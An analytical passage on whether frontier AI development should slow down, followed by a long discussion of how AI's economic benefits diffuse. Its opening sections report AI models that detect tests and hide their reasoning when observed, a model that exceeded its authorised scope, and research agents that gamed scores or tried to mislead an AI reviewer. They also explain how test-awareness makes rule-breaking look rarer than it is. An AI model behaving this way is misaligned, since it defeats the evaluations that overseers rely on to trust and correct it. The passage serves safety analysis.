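OpenAI paused training on GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks before giving it to a limited set of users, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. The pause shows that a company can stop profitable work when it is worried, but it doesn't establish that the model was safe afterwards. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* reports that, about half the time, Astra could detect that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI released the model even though the testers had told the company that they could not say whether it was safe.

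Suppose a model never breaks the rules when it recognises a test, but breaks them in 10 per cent of other tasks. If it recognises half the tests, testers will see violations in 5 per cent of tests. If it recognises 95 per cent, they will see violations in only 0.5 per cent, and the problem will look 20 times rarer than it is. A more capable model could therefore seem better behaved just because it was better at spotting tests.

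In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Finding this problem before release is good evidence that testing is worth doing, but it can't establish that models which pass are aligned. OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by late November, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

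### AI that does alignment research

AI might also help people keep control by doing alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten problems that researchers can already measure, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to two days proposing training methods, trying them on a small model and sharing the results. Each attempt took about half an hour of training. The score was zero if any of several benchmarks failed to improve, so an agent could not succeed by improving only one.

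The best methods reduced all ten problems, including on benchmarks the agents had not worked on. They also helped in nearly all the longer test conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The researchers' ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents because their result was the best of about 150 attempts with noisy scores, and the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing how the ideas performed.

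A fairer experiment gave some agents a human idea to start from and let others choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so human direction may matter less when the goal is easy to measure, although people had still picked the problems and the benchmarks.

The monitors caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model and hoped for a luckier score, but eight tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved their plans. Chen and colleagues did not report any method that came from a cheating attempt. They caution that these agents were not trying hard to escape notice, so the low rate is weak evidence about a system that was trying to.

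In the experiment most relevant to self-improvement, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data to align an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65 per cent in an audit of the same ten problems, close to the 72 per cent scored by the version Anthropic released. A weaker AI can therefore do useful alignment work on a stronger one. But the two models were only 2 points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

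All of these experiments concern problems that someone knows how to measure. Agents have no score to improve when a failure is new or very rare, and human judges may not recognise a wrong answer in more open-ended research. Some failures may also take days to appear. If each attempt had taken three days instead of half an hour, five agents would have needed about 90 days to make 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues worry that capability research will get quicker feedback than alignment research, so alignment could fall behind even if AI speeds up both.

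### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei made much the same argument for the whole industry on 12 September 2026. He wrote that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. His reasons were the Hugging Face attack and a drastic acceleration in AI progress since about the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI's growing role in building AI. Epoch AI's index did not yet show this acceleration, although companies see their newest systems before anyone else does.

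He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models are much more informative, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. The extra time would also go to testing and to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

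Delaying AI could delay cures, which is a personal concern for Amodei because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, so if AI could cure most of it, millions of people would die because of a year's delay. But a reduction of one percentage point in the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone would save about 80 million lives on average. A year's delay is easy to justify if it reduces the risk by that much, but hard to justify if the risk is negligible or companies would waste the year.

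Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Companies admit independent evaluators, who get access like an employee's and can check whether the company follows its own safety rules.
2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

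Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Infobae reports that the evaluators can publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company can remove sensitive information but can't remove a finding for being unfavourable.

### The critics of the plan

Infobae points out that this commitment lets others watch what Anthropic does, but that any real slowdown depends on other companies and governments. In June, Anthropic had similarly supported a pause only if several leading laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). 80,000 Hours argues that no company wants to go first because one that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. OpenAI has said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

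Companies could escape this by slowing down together, but an agreement among competitors to restrict their products may break antitrust law. Lawfare argues that uncertainty over the law already discourages companies from cooperating on safety. Altman supported Amodei's call, promised to admit evaluators too, and said companies could begin without waiting for an antitrust exemption.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse but doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that preserved every company's position would benefit Anthropic. This is a good reason to have someone other than Amodei set the rules, though it doesn't make the Hugging Face incident any less worrying.

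The plan also needs a way to measure speed. Amodei compares a limit on self-improvement to the treaties that capped American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* replies that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one answering questions about recipes. The nuclear test ban of 1963 covered only the tests that other countries could detect from a distance. Embedded evaluators might solve this problem inside a cooperating company, but they would not help with a country that refused to admit them.

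Governments were less receptive than the industry. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to protect American dominance. That accusation had some basis, since Amodei also wanted tighter controls on China's access to advanced chips.

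### What has happened since September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) set out principles for a law that would require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of AI self-improvement, and let regulators block models that lack adequate safeguards. He reported that outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, and welcomed a new channel for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other.

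Anthropic also slowed down a little on its own by postponing the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that no safety incident prompted the delay and the company moved more than 100 people from capabilities work to alignment and security. This answers part of Infobae's criticism, though six weeks is much less than the year or two that Amodei had said would make a large difference.

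Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, and Amodei wants a legal wait of 60 to 90 days for models that could build their successors without people. Such a wait hardly matters while each generation takes many months. It would matter a great deal if AI could build a successor in days, because a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year and a 90-day wait only four. It would therefore slow the very fast loop in *AI 2027*, where AI would otherwise do about two years of research in two weeks.

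In November, OpenAI proposed a way to measure the pace of AI progress. It published figures on how well its models predict text after the first stage of training, and asked other companies to do the same. Shared figures would make it easier to see whether progress was accelerating. But they would not reflect improvements from later training, and outsiders would have to trust each company's numbers unless evaluators checked them.

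thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes many of these steps but finds them weaker than they sound. The evaluators don't have the full access of an employee, because companies want to protect their trade secrets. A company could also write a risk report that satisfied the law without revealing much. Amodei still rejects a complete pause as impractical and undesirable, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In thezvi's view, he has explained neither why he believes it can be done nor how the company would find out that it was wrong.

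## From discoveries to widespread use and economic growth

Amodei proposes that an AI company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model. That is short compared with the time people have usually needed to put a new technology to work. In *Is AI a "Normal Technology"?*, Tim O'Reilly interviews the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who divides that time into four stages. Invention produces a new capability, such as a language model that can write code. Product development turns it into something people can rely on, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early users then find out what the product is good for and where it fails. The last and slowest stage is adaptation, in which whole industries, and sometimes laws, change to suit the technology.

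Making a century of discoveries in ten years would speed up the first stage. Most of the benefits Amodei describes, such as far fewer deaths from cancer, arrive only in the last two stages.

### How American factories adopted electricity

A 19th-century factory had one large steam engine or waterwheel, which turned a central shaft. Belts ran from the shaft to every machine. Long shafts wasted power, so owners put the machines on several floors to keep them near the engine. One broken gear could stop the whole factory.

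Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still made up less than 5 per cent of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories, according to Fat Tail Daily's *Mind the Gap* (2026), which retells a 1990 paper by the economist Paul David. Their share took roughly another two decades to reach half. Early adopters gained little because they replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, which was reasonable since the old equipment still worked.

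The large gains from electricity came in the 1920s, when factory owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of production, stop one without stopping the others, and build lighter, single-story factories.

The same pace would leave little time for benefits within Amodei's decade. Suppose inventions spread along an S-shaped curve as those motors did, from 5 per cent of their possible uses to 50 per cent in 20 years. An invention that had reached 5 per cent when powerful AI arrived would reach about 19 per cent ten years later. One that reached 5 per cent halfway through the decade would be at 10 per cent by the end. At five times the speed, those figures would be 99 and 68 per cent.

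Electrification may be too pessimistic a model for medicine, because a doctor can prescribe a new pill without rebuilding the hospital. The economist Paul Krugman thinks electrification is a good comparison for AI, but he gives equal weight to two other episodes. The productivity boom after the Second World War did not come from radical new technologies, and the later boom driven by information technology ended disappointingly early. So a major invention doesn't guarantee a long boom, even after a delay.

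### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They expect this slow pace even if AI capabilities keep improving rapidly, and they consider "superintelligence", as people usually imagine it, incoherent.

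One of their reasons is that organisations are cautious where mistakes could do serious harm. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an economist's summary of the essay, Batabyal (2026) highlights a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software company Epic sold the tool to hospitals, but when outside researchers checked it at one hospital system, it missed about two thirds of the cases. One sign it used was that a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, which made its predictions look better than they were. Hospitals would have been right to wait for such a check before using the tool.

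Elsewhere, the limit is how quickly people and organisations change their habits. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology despite its obvious drawbacks. They also argue that many of the easy gains from software have already been made, so the steps that are still slow are often slow because of regulation or other outside constraints.

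They add that competition can cancel out the gains from AI in law and scientific research. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write ten times as many pages, neither client is better off.

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the claim that AI will remove these limits itself, because many of them lie outside the AI system. A model can greatly improve its own design without changing who may prescribe a drug or how a hospital trains its nurses. They think many of these limits should stay outside the system, because the limits let people shape how AI is used.

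This is a good answer to the idea that self-improvement alone would transform the economy. It is a weaker answer to Amodei, who expects AI to act on the outside world. A very capable system could design a cheaper clinical trial, retrain nurses or draft a better regulation. Such a system could plausibly remove limits caused by a shortage of skill or money, but not limits that people keep on purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

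### Fast adoption and the 2026 revision

Critics can reply that AI can spread faster than electricity did. Factory owners had to buy motors and reorganise their buildings to use electricity, whereas a new AI model can reach hundreds of millions of people on its release day through devices they already own. Sufficiently capable AI could also do much of the adaptation itself, for example by rewriting a company's procedures or helping to start new companies that have no old procedures to change.

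The 2026 LessWrong post *ai is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this would not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. This is correct, because slow early growth can be followed by very different later paths.

The usual evidence for rapid diffusion is that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Facebook, Netflix or Spotify. Narayanan and Kapoor object to this comparison because social networks become useful only once other people have joined, Spotify at first required an invitation, and Netflix charged a subscription. They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. Almost a year after OpenAI gave users access to its "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent used them on any given day. In their original essay, they cite an August 2024 survey in which about 40 per cent of American adults had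 used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Two months is too short to show that anyone has reorganised their work. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that growth slowed sharply after the first curious users joined, and that it took another year to go from 100 million users to 200 million, but the slowdown did not last. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and its revenue more than tripled that year. Customers who keep paying presumably find the product useful, so revenue is better evidence of usefulness than a count of accounts, though it doesn't show how much customers gain.

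Narayanan and Kapoor have since changed their emphasis. In their 2025 essay, they wrote that keeping control of AI needed no drastic policy interventions. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote that adapting to advanced AI will need "dramatic institutional change". They announced a research organisation, STABL, which will study the bottlenecks and regularly test how close AI is to improving itself, a subject the 2025 essay hardly discussed. Their central prediction is still that human and organisational change will limit the pace more than AI capabilities do.

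Kapoor and colleagues class the forecast of a compressed century as "technological determinism", a view that often ignores organisational and regulatory bottlenecks. That is unfair to Amodei, who includes human constraints among the limits he discusses and has proposed reforms to drug approval. Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who point to slow clinical trials without going on to ask whether drug testing can become faster, and Amodei says much the same. They still disagree about how quickly institutions can change once AI gives them a strong reason to.

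### What companies have gained so far

Programming should be a favourable case, because developers took up AI early and can distribute software at almost no cost. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise in proportion.

Amdahl's law can explain a gap of this size. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast but releases only 1.3 times as fast, coding would have taken about 36 per cent of the time needed for a release before AI. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56 per cent. This is a rough illustration, because more activity does not necessarily mean faster work, and some of the extra code may have improved existing products or been worth little.

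Figures for companies as a whole show a similar gap. The share of American firms that told the US Census they use AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, in answer to the same question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok in August 2026. At that rate, it would pass half in about five years, much sooner than electric motors did. But a firm can count as a user without changing how it works, so the figure measures the third of Narayanan's stages rather than the fourth.

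In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Profits are an imperfect guide to AI's benefits. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs, competition may force them to pass the savings to customers. Firms may also be spending now on changes that will pay off later, as factory owners did.

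Cunningham and colleagues point out that economic output also affects AI progress, because higher output pays for more computing and data. Slow diffusion could therefore delay the discoveries too, if customers gain too little from AI to keep paying for its growth.

### Why Acemoglu and Jones disagree

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in 2024 that over ten years AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.55 per cent, and GDP by at most 0.9 per cent. He multiplied the share of tasks affected by the saving on each:

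- AI could affect about 20 per cent of the economy's tasks, and firms could profitably use it for 23 per cent of those within ten years. This comes to 4.6 per cent of all tasks.
- Labour costs on those tasks would fall by about 27 per cent. Labour is a little over half of the total cost, so the total would fall by about 15 per cent.
- A 15 per cent saving on 4.6 per cent of tasks raises productivity by about 0.7 per cent. Acemoglu reduced this to 0.55 per cent because some of the tasks would be harder for AI to learn.

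These inputs describe the AI of the early 2020s, and powerful AI would exceed them. But if AI took over the full 20 per cent of tasks and halved their cost, productivity would rise by only about 10 per cent, or 1 per cent a year for a decade. The method can't produce a forecast of a century of progress, because automating each task yields a saving only once.

Charles Jones, whose 1995 model underlies the research production function, asked in 2024 what would happen if machines could also produce ideas. The number of human researchers would then no longer limit growth. He supposed, as a thought experiment and not a forecast, that growth might reach 10 per cent a year, and used that figure to work out how much risk of human extinction people should accept in return.

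In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) attribute the difference between Acemoglu's and Jones's forecasts to their assumptions about whether AI changes the process of science. Acemoglu leaves out any such change, because large advances of that kind "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame". Jones starts from it. In Acemoglu's calculation, GDP gets a one-time increase and then grows at its old rate, whereas in Jones's the growth rate itself rises and the extra growth compounds.

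Jones's later work moved towards Acemoglu's conclusion. In 2026, he and Christopher Tonetti modelled an economy of "weak links", in which tasks are complements and the slowest ones hold back the rest. In the model, automation eventually sped up growth, but output was only 4 per cent above its old path after 20 years and 19 per cent above it after 40.

The table shows how each assumption would affect an economy that starts at 100 and would otherwise grow by 2 per cent a year. It assumes that Acemoglu's gain occurs once and lasts.

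| Assumption | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 149 | 221 |
| Acemoglu's upper limit, a single gain of 0.9 per cent | 150 | 223 |
| Jones and Tonetti's gradual acceleration | 155 | 263 |
| Growth doubles to 4 per cent | 219 | 480 |
| Jones's thought experiment, 10 per cent growth | 673 | 4,526 |

In separate work in 2026, Jones calculated that even unlimited automation of all cognitive labour, which accounts for about a third of GDP, would raise output by only 50 per cent. This is Amdahl's law applied to the whole economy, since 1/(1 − 1/3) is 1.5. Spread over ten years, this gain would add an extraordinary 4 percentage points or so to annual growth. By comparison, a century of growth at 2 per cent makes an economy seven times as large.

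The weak-links results depend on the slowest tasks staying slow. If AI designed robots that could do the work of builders and nurses cheaply, the limit on growth would rise. Neither Jones's result nor Acemoglu's rules out a century of progress in biology within a decade, because GDP is a poor measure of health. For example, a cheap cure for a rare disease would add almost nothing to GDP.

Agrawal and colleagues take a middle position. They expect AI to help scientists search for ideas and designs, but assume that human judgement will be hard for it to match for perhaps ten years. They would call even a doubling of growth, from 2 to 4 per cent, transformational. In their model, scientific productivity is the product of four terms, which represent choosing questions, generating ideas, designing tests and carrying out those tests. Doubling any one term permanently doubles the growth rate of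 knowledge.

That is more optimistic than it sounds, because the model sets β at zero, which assumes that ideas do not get harder to find. If they do get harder, the extra growth would fade. Agrawal and colleagues also find that AI's benefit to science depends on how many scientists are expert in using it, so the spread of that expertise matters inside laboratories too.

### Whether the benefits reach poor countries

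In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei hopes that economies in the developing world could grow by about 20 per cent a year. Half of that growth would come from better economic decisions with AI's help, and half from the spread of new technology. He calls this a dream scenario, and says it would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years.

The arithmetic supports only the later end of that range. Amodei puts the region's income at $2,000 a person. If that grew by 20 per cent a year, it would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, slightly below China's roughly $13,000. If the 20 per cent refers to the whole economy and the population grows by 2.5 per cent a year, income per person would reach only about $9,700 after ten years. China grew by about 10 per cent a year in its three fastest decades.

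Amodei is less sure of widespread use and economic growth than of the cures, because so much depends on human choices. He doubts that AI could centrally plan an economy, or that governments should let it try. He is more hopeful about distributing medicines, because a well-organised campaign can deliver a vaccine even in a poor country.

The history of smallpox supports both his hope and the case for caution. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, but the disease was still killing people in poor countries in the 1960s. The World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. Stopping the disease took ten years once governments had agreed on the goal and paid for the work, but they had taken more than a century and a half to agree.

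Many cheap treatments have never had such a campaign. Oral rehydration salts, a mixture of sugar and salts that parents dissolve in water, prevent children with diarrhoea from dying of dehydration. In the late 1960s, doctors showed that the method worked, and a packet costs well under a dollar. Yet fewer than half of the children who need the salts receive them, and diarrhoea still kills hundreds of thousands of young children a year.

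Most health workers in India know about oral rehydration salts for child diarrhoea, but few prescribe them. *What drives poor quality of care for child diarrhea?* (Wagner and colleagues, 2024) used randomised experiments to separate three explanations. Health workers' belief that patients did not want the salts accounted for 42 per cent of the failure to prescribe them, stock shortages for 6 per cent, and the profit from selling other drugs for 5 per cent.

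Unlike a better treatment, an AI adviser might correct that mistaken belief by telling parents to ask for the salts. This would work only if parents had a phone, could reach a clinic, and trusted the advice.
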